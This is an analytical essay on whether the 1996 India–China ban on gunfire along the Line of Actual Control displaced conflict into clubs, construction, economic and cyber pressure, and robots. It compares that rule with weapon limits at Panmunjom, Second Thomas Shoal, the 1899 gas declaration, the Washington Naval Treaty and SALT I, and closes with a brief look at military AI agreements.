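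A Chinese military newspaper reported that new militia units, including men from a mixed martial arts club, had paraded in Lhasa, the capital of Tibet. The parade took place on 15 June 2020, the day of the Galwan fight, so the men must have joined earlier, though many foreign reports presented the units as China's response to the fight. The brawls in May could have prompted the recruitment, but the Chinese commander in Tibet did not say so.

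The claim that China used a microwave weapon against Indian soldiers is probably false. In November 2020, Jin Canrong, a professor of international relations in Beijing, said the Chinese army had used one to drive Indian soldiers off two hilltops in late August, and that the soldiers began to vomit within 15 minutes. Newspapers around the world repeated the story, but Jin gave no evidence, and the Indian Army called it fake. It also conflicts with known events, since Indian troops took the heights south of Pangong Lake at that time and stayed there through the winter. The story appealed to people because such a weapon would get around the rule by hurting soldiers without a shot.

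The rule can't be the only cause of the clubs, though. It had been in force for many years before anyone reported nail-studded clubs on the border, and the reports began only after patrols had started to block each other regularly. Soldiers turned to clubs only once they had a reason to fight as well as a rule against shooting.

### Tents, roads and troops

An army can also gain ground without a fight by settling on it and waiting to see whether the other side will force it to leave. The no-firing rule plausibly makes this easier, because soldiers who pitch a tent within range of the other army's rifles are relying on that army not to fire.

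In September 2015 Indian forces found a Chinese watchtower at Burtse, on the Depsang plains. The tower had a camera and gave the Chinese a view of an Indian police camp. Indian soldiers and border police tore it down and kept the camera until the Chinese returned to their original positions. *China's Coercive Tactics on the Line of Actual Control* (Sehgal and Maan, 2026), a study for an Indian army think tank, reports that local officers ended the standoff within a week.

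In 2017 a Chinese road crew brought bulldozers and excavators to Doklam, a plateau that both China and Bhutan claim, and Indian troops blocked the crew for 73 days. In July 2021 Chinese "civilians", as Sehgal and Maan call them, set up tents on the Indian side at Demchok and refused to leave. If they really were civilians, soldiers could hardly have shot at them even without the rule against gunfire.

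However, both armies were contesting ground by building on it long before 1996. Sehgal and Maan list the triggers of nine incidents between 1967 and 2020. Six were things that one side had built or was building, and two of those, the Indian wire at Nathu La and an Indian observation post at Sumdorong Chu, came before the rule. (Their list is hard to reconcile with their claim that the Chinese army has always started the trouble.) China's largest project of this kind, the road across Aksai Chin, dates from the 1950s.

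China behaves similarly in places where it has no such agreement with India to exploit. Boehlefeld sees the same tactic in the South China Sea, where China takes a little at a time and leaves its rival to decide whether a small loss is worth a fight. In the Himalayas, China has also built villages on disputed land, including land that Bhutan claims. India approved a programme in 2023 to develop villages on its own side of the border.

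Sehgal and Maan, like Gokhale, attribute much of the rise in incidents along the Line of Actual Control (LAC) to better Chinese roads and bases. They add that India then also built roads and patrolled more, so the two sides' patrols met more often. This explanation does not depend on the no-firing rule.

The events of 2020 also suggest that China made a decision about the dispute itself. Tellis (2020), in *Hustling in the Himalayas*, inferred from the number of places involved that China had planned the incursions and that its top leaders had approved them. The planners may well have counted on Indian soldiers not to shoot. But about five years later Joshi, in *Diplomacy, Sanctions, and Military Might*, still called the incursions unexplained. Without Chinese records, nobody can say whether the planners would have acted differently if there had been no rule.

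The build-up of troops and artillery looks more like insurance against the rule's failure than a way around it, because artillery is no substitute for the rifles that soldiers may not fire. Both countries sent tens of thousands of soldiers to Ladakh in 2020, and the Lowy Institute expected the line to remain more heavily militarised afterwards. Gokhale cites satellite evidence from 2022 of a new Chinese divisional headquarters with hardened shelters for weapons. Armies that fully trusted the rule would have less need for these deployments and shelters.

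### Counting the incursions

If the rule made it safer to push forward, it should have led to more incursions. In *Rising tension in the Himalayas* (2022), Brethouwer, Fokkink and colleagues counted Chinese incursions from 2006 to 2020. They searched a news database for unauthorized Chinese entries into Indian or disputed territory on foot, by vehicle or by air. They kept a case only if several independent outlets had documented it, and left out those that only the Indian government had reported. They did not count Indian incursions because they found too few with independent confirmation.

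Brethouwer and colleagues found media reports of 120 incursions in 15 years, 80 in the Western sector and 20 each in the Middle and Eastern sectors. The Indian government counted far more, an average of 334 a year for 2006–2019, because it included minor traces such as food cans left behind by a Chinese patrol. The official average rose from about 260 a year in 2006–2012 to 407 in 2013–2019, and the media average rose from about four to about 11. The researchers treat the standoff at Depsang in April 2013 as the turning point.

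The two counts differ most in 2019, when the government recorded 663 incursions, its highest figure, and the researchers found only three in the press. They think officials played down the trouble while Modi and Xi were holding friendly summits. Without 2019, the two series match reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.69. The researchers admit that their data reflect media attention as much as incursions.

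They also tested whether the incursions were random by putting the 80 western ones in order of date and counting the runs, or unbroken stretches at the same place. A random order would produce about 63 runs, but they found 50, so the incursions tended to bunch at one place before moving to another. In 2017, for example, seven of the eight western incursions were at Pangong Lake, and in 2018 six of the seven were at Depsang.

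The researchers compare this pattern to the Colonel Blotto game, in which two players divide their soldiers among several battlefields and whoever sends more soldiers to a battlefield wins it. A player with fewer soldiers does better to concentrate them on a few battlefields and give up the rest. China's incursions resembled this weaker player's strategy, and the researchers concluded that China had planned them to gain control of particular areas.

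The bunching is weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because a single standoff can produce several reported incursions at the same place within days. The researchers excluded repeats within ten days from some of their other tests, but the figure of 50 runs includes them.

The comparison with Colonel Blotto is still useful for thinking about displacement, because players win that game by how they distribute their troops, and nobody shoots. That fairly describes a contest under a no-firing rule, but it would also describe two armies that avoided gunfire only because they feared a war.

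The data can't show whether the rule caused the incursions, because they begin in 2006, ten years after the 1996 agreement, and include no earlier period for comparison. The text of the rule also stayed the same from 2006 to 2019 while the official count of incursions rose from 265 to 663, so the rule alone can't explain the rise. It may still have contributed, since roads made it possible to send more patrols to the line and the rule may have made officers more willing to send them.

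### Apps, investment and power grids

On 29 June 2020, two weeks after Galwan, India banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok. By the end of the year it had banned more than 200. In July it required companies from countries that share a land border with India to register with the government before bidding for public contracts. Boehlefeld thinks India used the technology bans to seek indirect leverage over China, because driving Chinese troops out by force could have led to a larger war.

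India introduced its best-known limit on Chinese investment before the Galwan clash, so the clash did not cause it. On 17 April 2020 the government announced that investors from countries with a land border with India would need its approval, saying it wanted to stop opportunistic takeovers of Indian companies during the pandemic. The clash may explain why the restriction lasted so long.

The app bans did take the place of a military response, so in a loose sense the conflict shifted toward economic means. But India had stronger reasons than the no-firing rule to avoid a military response, because China was richer and had nuclear weapons. India's treatment of Pakistan also suggests that economic retaliation doesn't depend on a ban on gunfire. In February 2019 India raised customs duties on Pakistani goods to 200 per cent, in a year when the two armies were shooting at each other almost daily.

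The measures did not stop India from trading with China. The Wire's *Is There a Danger of War in the Himalaya?* reports that trade between the two countries grew by 43 per cent in 2021. In January 2026 India introduced a new business visa for Chinese visitors and was easing its limits on Chinese companies in public tenders, according to the news digest published with Ganguly (2026), in *Sino-Indian Relations*. Jacob, in *Rethinking India’s Relations with China*, regards the thaw as limited and tactical.

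Some other forms of pressure began before the Galwan clash. Gokhale writes that after 2007–08 China denied visas to Indians born in Arunachal Pradesh and gave Chinese or Tibetan names to towns there. Ganguly describes a rivalry that also extends to Nepal, Bhutan and the Indian Ocean. He considers China's ties with Pakistan the most serious problem for India after the border, and cites evidence that China gave Pakistan real-time intelligence during the fighting of May 2025. China has armed Pakistan since the 1960s, so that policy cannot have begun because of the 1996 rule.

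The claims about cyberattacks are harder to assess. On 12 October 2020 a power failure in Mumbai stopped trains and left hospitals on generators. The following February, Recorded Future, an American security company, reported that a group linked to China had been targeting India's power sector since mid-2020, including centres that balance supply and demand on the grid. The New York Times suggested a possible connection to the blackout, but Recorded Future said it could not establish one. A minister in the state government suspected sabotage, while India's national power minister blamed human error.

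In April 2022 the company reported new intrusions at seven grid control centres in northern India, near Ladakh. India's power minister said the attempts had failed, and China denied involvement. The evidence for intrusions is fairly good, but there is no public proof of damage. The American government has also accused Chinese state hackers of breaking into power and water networks in the United States. The Himalayan ban on gunfire is unlikely to explain that campaign, because the United States has no land border with China.

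### Drones and robot dogs

China has been testing four-legged robots in the regions that face India. Younten (2026), in *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, collected reports from Chinese state media and official army accounts, and found such robots in all the major ground formations of the Western Theatre Command:

- In March 2025 soldiers in southern Xinjiang used armed "robot wolves", which can carry assault rifles, alongside drones and smaller robot dogs.
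- In July 2025 a robot dog and a drone scouted a mock enemy barracks at an altitude of 5,300 metres.
- In December 2025 troops in Tibet used robot dogs above 4,300 metres to scout, clear mines, attack targets and bring medical supplies.
- In April 2026 state television showed a robot in Tibet with an acoustic weapon, which projects disorienting sound to drive hidden opponents into the open.

India sent about 100 robot dogs to high-altitude border areas in 2024 for surveillance and supply. That October it was still considering whether to arm them against drones. Both armies also fly drones near the line. In December 2017 an Indian drone crashed on the Chinese side near Sikkim. China protested and India blamed a technical fault, but the incident did not lead to fighting.

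Nearly all the evidence about China's robots on the border comes from exercises that the Chinese army chose to publicize, so Younten may go too far in describing them as part of China's "standing doctrine" there. Younten also notes that the robots' batteries reportedly last less than five hours and that many Chinese units lack the skills and confidence to use autonomous systems in the field. No report describes a robot taking part in a face-off.

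The robots are not good evidence of displacement either. They carry rifles, so they do not give soldiers a way to fight without gunfire, even if lawyers could argue about whether the 1996 text covers them. In October 2025 the Chinese army used the same kind of armed robot in an assault exercise aimed at Taiwan, where no similar border agreement applies. China also has a practical reason to want robots in Tibet, because many of its soldiers come from the lowlands and get sick at high altitude. The acoustic weapon comes closest to a substitute for guns, since it could disorient a patrol without a shot, but the reported test concerned ordinary combat.

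Robots could still make face-offs more frequent if armies start using them on patrol. An officer who loses a robot does not have to explain a death to a family, so he may take risks with robots that he would not take with his men.

### How safety can encourage small clashes

Nuclear strategists have worried about a similar problem since the 1950s. In 1954 the British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart argued that to the extent that the hydrogen bomb makes full-scale war less likely, "it increases the possibility of limited war". Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia* traces the idea from Liddell Hart to the American scholars Glenn Snyder and Robert Jervis.

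This is the stability–instability paradox. If a government is sure that its rival will avoid all-out war, a small attack looks fairly safe, because the rival is unlikely to respond with a large one.

The no-firing rule could have the same effect at a lower level. A patrol leader who believes he risks a beating at worst may block a path he would have left alone if he risked being shot. In RSIS's *China-India* (2020), Rajesh Basrur applies the paradox to this border. He argues that nuclear rivals have in practice avoided large conventional wars as well as nuclear ones, and have fought in smaller ways instead. He cites a count of 30 incidents between India and China from 2003 to 2014, with two in the first three years and 16 in the last three. But both countries already had nuclear weapons and the no-firing rule in 2003, so neither the weapons nor the rule can explain the rise without some further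 change, such as the new roads.

Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, point out that Jervis himself came to doubt that stability at the highest level of conflict makes small attacks safe. An attacker can't be sure that a small fight will stay small, and that doubt may be enough to deter him. The same applies on the LAC, because patrols may carry rifles and a soldier who swings a club can't be sure that nobody will shoot him.

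Studies of many countries give the paradox little support. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly more or less prone to low-level conflict than other pairs. Bailo and Goldsmith object that this kind of comparison includes pairs such as Tanzania and Turkey, which have almost no reason to fight and so are weak evidence about nuclear rivals.

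They used a different method, called synthetic control, on three pairs of rivals: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. For each pair, they combined data from other pairs of countries into an artificial pair that resembled the real one before it went nuclear, then compared the two after that point. Only one of the three real pairs behaved as the paradox predicts. In *Ignore the Paradox*, published by E-International Relations, they call the factual evidence for the paradox "very flimsy".

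*India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, an article in the journal *International Security*, disputes even the best-known example. It accepts that the paradox encouraged violence between the United States and the Soviet Union, but denies that it explains the fighting between India and Pakistan.

These studies are about nuclear weapons, so they apply to a ban on rifle fire only by analogy. But if the threat of nuclear war has no clear effect on the number of small clashes, there is little reason to assume that a ban on gunfire has a large effect.

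### When would more clashes outweigh milder ones?

A rule can encourage clashes and still save lives. The expected number of deaths is the number of clashes multiplied by the average number of deaths in each. Suppose that without a rule, two armies would clash five times in ten years and 20 soldiers would die each time, for a total of 100. Suppose also that a rule would cut the deaths per clash to two. If soldiers became bolder and clashed three times as often, 30 would die instead of 100. The total would return to 100 only if clashes rose tenfold, to 50.

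The same reasoning applies to the chance of war. If each clash independently has a chance *p* of becoming a war, the chance of at least one war in *n* clashes is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Clashes in ten years | Deaths per clash | Total deaths in clashes | Chance that a clash becomes a war | Chance of at least one war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
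| No rule | 5 | 20 | 100 | 2% | 9.6% |
| Rule, clashes triple | 15 | 2 | 30 | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| Rule, clashes rise tenfold | 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| Rule, clashes triple, but the risk of war per clash only halves | 15 | 2 | 30 | 1% | 14.0% |

In the last case the rule saves 70 lives in clashes but raises the chance of war from 9.6 to 14 per cent. If a war would kill 10,000 people, the extra risk adds about 440 expected deaths, far more than the 70 lives saved. So a rule that makes each clash much less bloody could still do harm if it did little to keep clashes from growing into wars.

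That case may be unrealistic for a ban on gunfire, because shooting causes most of the deaths in a clash and is also the act most likely to draw in artillery. A rule that prevents shooting should therefore reduce both risks. But the Galwan clash brought tens of thousands of troops and their tanks to the line without a shot being fired, which suggests that the danger of war can grow even when no one shoots.

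The sums also leave out land. An Indian officer could accept every number in the table and still think the rule is a bad deal for India because of the patrolling points it has lost in Ladakh.

Nobody has the figures needed to do this calculation for the real border. The official count of incursions rose by a little over half between 2006–2012 and 2013–2019, and Basrur's count of incidents rose eightfold over a decade. Neither is a count of violent clashes, and new roads explain at least part of both increases, so the rule alone probably did not make clashes ten times as common. It is far less certain how much the rule reduced the chance that any one clash would become a war, and small differences in that number affect the result most.

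## What happened when other rivals restricted one kind of weapon?

Nobody knows how many deaths the no-firing rule prevents in a typical clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers. Criminologists have better data on a similar question because police have recorded thousands of gun and knife attacks. States have also restricted particular weapons before, in places ranging from a Korean truce village to the world's oceans.

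### Guns and knives in Chicago

Marvin Wolfgang, an American criminologist, argued in 1958 that removing guns would prevent few killings, because an attacker who wanted someone dead would find another weapon. Ten years later, Zimring's *Is Gun Control Likely To Reduce Violent Killings?* tested this idea against Chicago police records for 1965 to 1967. The last column of the table is calculated from his counts.

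| Weapon | Non-fatal attacks | Deaths | Deaths per 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives | 16,127 | 391 | 2.4 |
| Guns | 5,583 | 777 | 12.2 |

A gun attack was about five times as likely to kill as a knife attack. If all the gun attackers had used knives and killed at the same rate as the knife attackers, about 150 people would have died instead of 777. Zimring declined to draw that conclusion, because people who chose a gun may have been more determined to kill than people who chose a knife.

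Zimring had several reasons to think that this difference in intent was small. In 1967, 82 per cent of the city's killings grew out of quarrels, and in more than half of all killings the police noted that someone had been drinking. Of the people who died by gunshot, 70 per cent had only one wound, although most guns hold more than one round. In four weeks of attacks that he studied closely from late 1967, knife attackers wounded the head, neck, shoulders or trunk in 70 per cent of cases, and gun attackers in 56 per cent. Even when he treated every gun attack as serious and counted only stab wounds to those areas as serious knife attacks, guns were two and a half times as deadly as knives. He concluded that eliminating guns would have a "quite substantial" effect on homicide, and that his data did not allow him to say more.

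The location of a wound is only a rough sign of what an attacker wanted. Later research partly avoided this problem by comparing guns with other guns. In Boston between 2010 and 2014, a shooting victim's odds of dying were about 4.5 times as high with a large-calibre gun as with a small-calibre one, although the number and location of wounds did not differ by calibre. Attackers with larger-calibre guns may still have been more determined, but then they would probably have hit their victims more times.

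*Hospital Costs and Fatality Rates of Traumatic Assaults by Mechanism* (Barry, Crealey and colleagues, 2022) gives death rates for assault victims who reached American hospitals from 2016 to 2018. Of those attacked with a gun, 15.3 per cent died, compared with 1.05 per cent for sharp weapons and 0.05 per cent for blunt ones. These raw rates are not adjusted for how badly the attackers wanted to hurt their victims.

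Going by the Indian army's figures, about 21 per cent of its casualties at Galwan died, a higher share than for gunshot victims in American hospitals. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since the hospital figures leave out people who died before they arrived and the army probably left out some minor injuries. But the gap between 21 per cent and the 0.05 per cent for blunt weapons in American hospitals is too large to be explained by differences in counting. The nails and the setting made clubs far deadlier at Galwan than blunt weapons are in an American city. Rifles would have been deadlier there too, but if the wounded can't reach a hospital, a ban on guns protects fighters less than one would expect from the Chicago figures.

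Attackers without guns may switch to knives. According to *Review of patterns in homicides by sharp force*, stabbings made up 38.1 per cent of homicides in one Czech jurisdiction from 2008 to 2020 and shootings 13.4 per cent, while shootings make up 75 per cent in the United States. These figures don't establish that attackers switch, because fewer shootings would raise the share of stabbings even if the number of stabbings stayed the same. *Firearms and violence in Europe*, a review of research, describes a study of 16 Western European countries over 30 years, in which stricter gun laws were associated with fewer homicides both with and without guns. That counts against simple switching, but it also suggests that countries with strict laws are more peaceful for other reasons, since it is hard to see how a gun law prevents stabbings.

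A ban can also push attackers toward worse weapons. GunCite, a gun-rights website, warns that people without handguns might turn to rifles and shotguns, which are much deadlier. It cites a survey of American prisoners in which well over 80 per cent of those who had often misused handguns said they would do so. The survey recorded only stated intentions, and rifles are hard to conceal. Still, Zimring had accepted the general point and compared guns with the deadliest weapon that attackers would probably use instead, which in most Chicago quarrels was a knife.

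### Guards without guns in Korea

The Joint Security Area at Panmunjom is the only place on the border between the two Koreas where their soldiers stand face to face. After the armistice of 1953, the rules allowed each side 35 guards on duty, armed with pistols or non-automatic rifles. Until 1976, guards from both sides could walk anywhere in the area.

On 18 August 1976, a work party from the United Nations Command, the American-led force responsible for the southern side of the Korean Demilitarized Zone, began pruning a poplar that blocked the view between two of its posts. A North Korean officer told the men to stop. When they carried on, his soldiers attacked them with clubs and the workers' axes. Two American officers, Arthur Bonifas and Mark Barrett, were killed within minutes, though neither side fired a shot.

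The fight began much as the Galwan clash did, when one side tried to stop the other from altering something on shared or disputed ground. But the axes were there to cut the tree, so the killings are poor evidence that the limit on guns led the guards to prepare other weapons.

Three days later, American and South Korean soldiers returned with chainsaws and cut the tree down. The guards beside the tree carried pistols and axe handles, roughly in line with the local rules, although South Korean commandos had smuggled in rifles. Attack helicopters and B-52 bombers flew in support, and an aircraft carrier waited off the coast. North Korean troops watched without interfering, and North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, called the killings regretful in a message. In September the two sides divided the area along the demarcation line and kept their guards apart, as India and China did in parts of Ladakh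 after Galwan.

The limit on guns did not always prevent gunfire. In November 1984 a Soviet visitor ran across the line to defect, and North Korean guards chased him and fired. Three North Koreans and one South Korean died in the firefight. The fighting ended the same day and did not spread beyond the area, even though both armies had large forces nearby.

In 2018 the two Koreas agreed to remove all guns from the Joint Security Area. The agreement, printed in the South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020), gave them and the United Nations Command 20 days to clear mines and five more to withdraw guard posts and firearms. The three parties planned to follow this with two days of joint checks, according to *Koreas, UN to withdraw weapons, guard posts along key border area*. The United Nations Command announced on 29 October that it had verified the work (USFK's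 *UN Command and Ministry of National Defense Verify Demilitarization efforts at JSA* (2018)). The South Korean Ministry of National Defense later wrote of 35 guards "without a single pistol".

North and South Korea banned guards from carrying guns at Panmunjom, which India and China never tried on their border. The ban was easier there because only a few dozen guards work in a small area and a third party can look around, but it lasted only about five years. The ban was part of an agreement that South Korea partly suspended in November 2023, after the North launched a spy satellite. The North then abandoned all of it. Within days North Korean guards were carrying pistols while the South's guards remained unarmed, The Korea Times (2023) reported. By 20 December the United Nations Command was letting its guards carry guns again, citing the North's "armed security posture" (Stars and Stripes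 (2023)).

Everyone could see the pistols almost at once, so nobody was caught by surprise. But detecting the breach quickly didn't help once the wider agreement had collapsed, and rearming only required fetching weapons from the armoury.

### Knives and axes at Second Thomas Shoal

China and the Philippines have no agreement like the 1996 one between India and China, yet they have mostly confronted each other in the South China Sea without gunfire. At Second Thomas Shoal, which both countries claim, the Philippines keeps a small garrison on a warship that it ran aground in 1999. Chinese coast guard ships try to stop the boats that supply the garrison, mostly by blocking them, ramming them and firing water cannon.

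On 17 June 2024 Chinese crews surrounded, rammed and boarded a Philippine navy inflatable boat and wrecked its equipment with knives and axes, according to *Shifting Tactics at Second Thomas Shoal*, an analysis from AMTI, an American research project. *Chinese overwhelmed Filipinos at Ayungin*, which uses the shoal's Philippine name, also lists spears, tear gas, high-pitched sirens and strobe lights, and Bloomberg (2024) mentions rocks. One sailor lost a thumb, and Kheiriddin (2024), in *Marcos cools temperature in South China Sea*, notes that five needed treatment. Most of these details come from the Philippine armed forces. China's foreign ministry called its coast guard's conduct professional and restrained.

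The Philippine military said the Chinese also seized the Filipinos' guns, according to ABS-CBN's *Philippines says Chinese coast guard boarded navy vessels in South China Sea* (2024). So the Filipino sailors had firearms within reach and did not use them, even while men with axes climbed into their boat.

A 2021 Chinese law allows the coast guard to use lethal means against foreign ships in waters that China claims, according to Wikipedia's *June 2024 Second Thomas Shoal incident*. Chinese law therefore doesn't explain the choice of weapons. A more likely reason is the 1951 defence treaty between the Philippines and the United States, under which an armed attack on a Philippine public vessel would trigger American commitments. AMTI judged the clash the closest yet to such an attack, but the Philippine government chose not to invoke the treaty.

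Less than three weeks earlier, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had said that the deliberate killing of a Filipino would come very close to an act of war. His limit depends on what happens to the victim rather than on the weapon used, so it is harder to avoid crossing. A sailor can decide not to fire a gun, but if he swings an axe in a pitching boat, he can't be sure that he will only injure someone.

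Chinese crews used blades at Second Thomas Shoal without any agreement like the 1996 one, so Chinese soldiers might have used clubs at Galwan without one too. This makes the clubs somewhat weaker evidence against the 1996 agreement. In both places, though, the attackers relied on the other side not to shoot. At sea, fear of a war that could involve the United States may be enough to create that expectation.

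In July 2024, China and the Philippines reached a provisional arrangement for supply trips, and the next trip passed without a clash. The two governments did not publish the text and publicly disagreed about what it required.

### Gas without shells

The 1899 Hague declaration on gas defined the forbidden weapon by how it reached the enemy. The parties, which came to include Germany, France and Britain, agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The ban applied only in wars between parties and lapsed if a non-party joined the war (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*).

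On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders along six kilometres of front and let the wind carry 150 tons of chlorine into the Allied trenches. *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I* (Friedrich and James, 2017) reports that the gas killed about 1,000 men and injured about 5,000. The attack used no projectiles, so it looks like a clear case of displacement.

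However, the ban on gas shells does not seem to be why Germany used cylinders in 1915. Friedrich and James write that Fritz Haber, the chemist behind the programme, would have preferred to fire the gas in shells but settled for cylinders because the army needed to save ammunition. German gunners had already fired shells with chemical irritants at the French in October 1914 and at the Russians in January 1915, with little effect (1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*). Haber did use the loophole as a defence later, telling a parliamentary committee in the early 1920s that Germany had used either no shells at all or shells that also contained explosives.

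Others noticed the gap during the war. In May 1915 a British member of parliament asked whether any convention banned gas that did not come from a projectile. Tennant, answering for the government, admitted that the declaration's terms covered only projectiles, but said its object was obviously to stop gas being spread by any means (Hansard (1915)). Even if releasing gas without projectiles complied with the declaration, it broke the general ban on poison in the Hague rules of 1907. Soldiers at Galwan likewise broke a broader rule than the one against gunfire.

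The narrow rule did not last much longer. Britain released its own gas at Loos in September 1915. Schmidt, a historian of chemical warfare, says that Britain then became the first country to break the literal terms of the declaration, with a mortar built to fire only chemical rounds. The German committee instead blamed French rifle grenades of August 1914. Armies fired about 66 million gas shells during the war, and by one count gas killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured 1.3 million.

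The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the gap by covering gas however an army delivered it. Later treaties went further and defined chemical weapons by the purpose for which someone holds a chemical, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion (The Trench). A chemical weapon is therefore banned even if it uses a new compound or a new kind of sprayer.

Iddon's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn't Happen* recounts how Britain and Germany both had huge stocks of gas in the Second World War but did not use them on the battlefield. The better wording of the 1925 Geneva Protocol can't be the main reason for this restraint. Italy was a party to the protocol and still used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36. The United States had signed but not ratified it, and refrained from using gas anyway.

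Fear of retaliation, Schelling's explanation, fits these cases better. Neither Ethiopia nor the Chinese troops whom Japan gassed could reply with gas. Germany did not use gas against armies that could retaliate, but it murdered prisoners with gas in its death camps. Fear was not the only reason for restraint, however. Legro (2000) points out that many of Germany's newest chemical agents were not ready for use when the war began, that raw materials were short, and that ordinary weapons were winning Germany's early campaigns. An article in The American Legion (2013) objects that in scores of other wars, armies with chemical weapons did not use them against enemies who had none. Revulsion, habit or doubts about the weapon's usefulness must explain some of those cases.

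### Cruisers after the battleship limit

The clearest case of displacement among the arms treaties followed the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers. The treaty set total tonnages in a ratio of 5 each for Britain and the United States, 3 for Japan, and about 1.7 each for France and Italy (*On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*).

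The treaty let cruisers, which were smaller and faster warships, weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, but it did not limit their number, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. The United States had wanted to extend the ratio to other ships but failed because France objected.

Navies soon began to build cruisers right up to the limit, because once one country had 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns, any rival that built smaller ones risked losing a duel. This hurt Britain, which thought it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire and could not afford that many of the new size. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, this problem led Britain to seek lower limits at conferences in 1927 and 1930.

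The second conference, in London, capped heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. It also limited the total tonnage of light cruisers, defined as those with guns of no more than 6.1 inches (Naval Gazing, 2019). This second limit also shifted the competition to another kind of ship, as the United States and Japan designed "light" cruisers of close to 10,000 tons with fifteen of the smaller guns each. Japan later replaced the guns on its ships with 8-inch ones.

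The race in cruisers did not cancel out the treaty's gains, because a cruiser cost much less than a battleship and the large battleship programmes of 1921 stopped. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, argues that the treaty cut spending and prevented an arms race despite "extensive cheating by the Japanese". It adds that Japan got a larger share than its economy could have sustained in an open race. Japan's leaders disagreed and gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

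### More warheads on the same missiles

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement at the end of their first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It froze the number of land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles at 1,054 silos for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and capped launch tubes on submarines. It did not cover bombers or limit warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

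A missile can carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. By the mid-1970s the United States had put missiles with three warheads each into 550 of its silos, raising the number of warheads in those silos from 550 to 1,650 without adding any launchers. The Soviet Union followed with larger missiles, some of which could carry up to ten warheads.

The treaty probably did not cause most of this growth. The American programme was well under way before the signing (FAS), and the first of the three-warhead missiles entered service in 1970. The talks had been due to open in the autumn of 1968 but started a year late, and during the delay the United States successfully tested multiple warheads, about five years ahead of the Soviet Union. *SALT Treaties* blames that delay for the lack of any limit on them. The cap on launchers made each launcher more valuable, which gave both countries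 another reason to add warheads, but mainly the two governments left unrestricted something the United States was already doing.

The negotiators also had a practical reason to count launchers rather than the warheads that would destroy cities. Launchers were easier to verify. Satellites could photograph silos, and each country promised not to interfere with the other's checks (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation), but a satellite can't see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

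### Why did some limits work better than others?

| Case | What the limit covered | What it left open | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1953 | Number of guards and type of gun | Hand weapons | Axe killings in 1976, a firefight in 1984 |
| Korea, 2018 | All firearms in the Joint Security Area | Quick rearmament | About five years without guns |
| Second Thomas Shoal | No written ban, but a US treaty covers armed attack | Ramming and blades | Injuries, but no reported gunfire in the 2024 clash |
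| Gas, 1899 | Gas projectiles | Cylinders | Chlorine clouds, then millions of gas shells |
| Gas, Second World War | All use of gas in war | Explosives and fire | Almost no battlefield gas between the major powers |
| Washington, 1922 | Battleship and carrier tonnage | Number of cruisers | Fewer battleships and a cruiser race |
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Warheads and bombers | More warheads per launcher |

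These seven cases show how each feature can go wrong, but not which one matters most, because the cases were picked for their variety and several features changed together.

A definition fails when it leaves out a close substitute. Gas from a cylinder damages the lungs just as gas from a shell does, and a cruiser with fifteen 6-inch guns is nearly as useful as one with fewer 8-inch guns. The ban on all gas left armies no such substitute, and "no shots" has the same advantage as a recognisable limit. But breadth alone isn't enough, since soldiers have broken India and China's general ban on force far more often than their narrower ban on gunfire.

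A limit that holds also does less good when armies have effective substitutes for the banned weapon. Armies in the Second World War lost little by giving up gas because they had explosives and firebombs, and they killed tens of millions of people without it. A club is a much poorer substitute for a rifle, so a ban on gunfire does more good but is harder for losing soldiers to keep.

Visible breaches make cheating harder, but visibility didn't save the rules of 1899 or 2018. The gas cloud at Ypres, for example, was obvious to everyone there. Visibility can still let the other side respond before it falls far behind. The naval limits were weaker in this respect, because an inspector on the quay can count a ship's guns but can't see how much the ship weighs.

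Fear of retaliation in kind restrains a government only if it expects the other side to be able to retaliate in time. Before the gas attack at Ypres, the German command ignored a few people who warned that the Allies would soon reply with gas. By 1917 Haber thought mustard gas made sense only if Germany could win within a year, before its enemies caught up, according to a biographer whom Friedrich and James quote. Germany used it anyway, and France was producing its own by the following summer. The United States was also ahead in missiles with multiple warheads when it negotiated SALT I. It kept limits on them out of the agreement, and within a few years the Soviet Union had them too.

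## What limits on military AI have states agreed to so far?

No treaty yet specifically limits military AI. The United States and China have both said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and they have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. An American official says they also agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations, but China's published account of their meeting does not mention military use. A larger group of states has signed a voluntary declaration, and 128 states have agreed to spend two more years working on a text about autonomous weapons.

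### What is there to limit?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some are decades old. The US Navy says its Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles, can search for a target, track it, fire and judge the result by itself. Israel has sold both China and India the Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Neither weapon needs modern AI, so it is hard to define what a ban should cover. A ban on all autonomous weapons would take away defences that navies have long relied on, while a ban on AI in weapons might not cover the Harpy.

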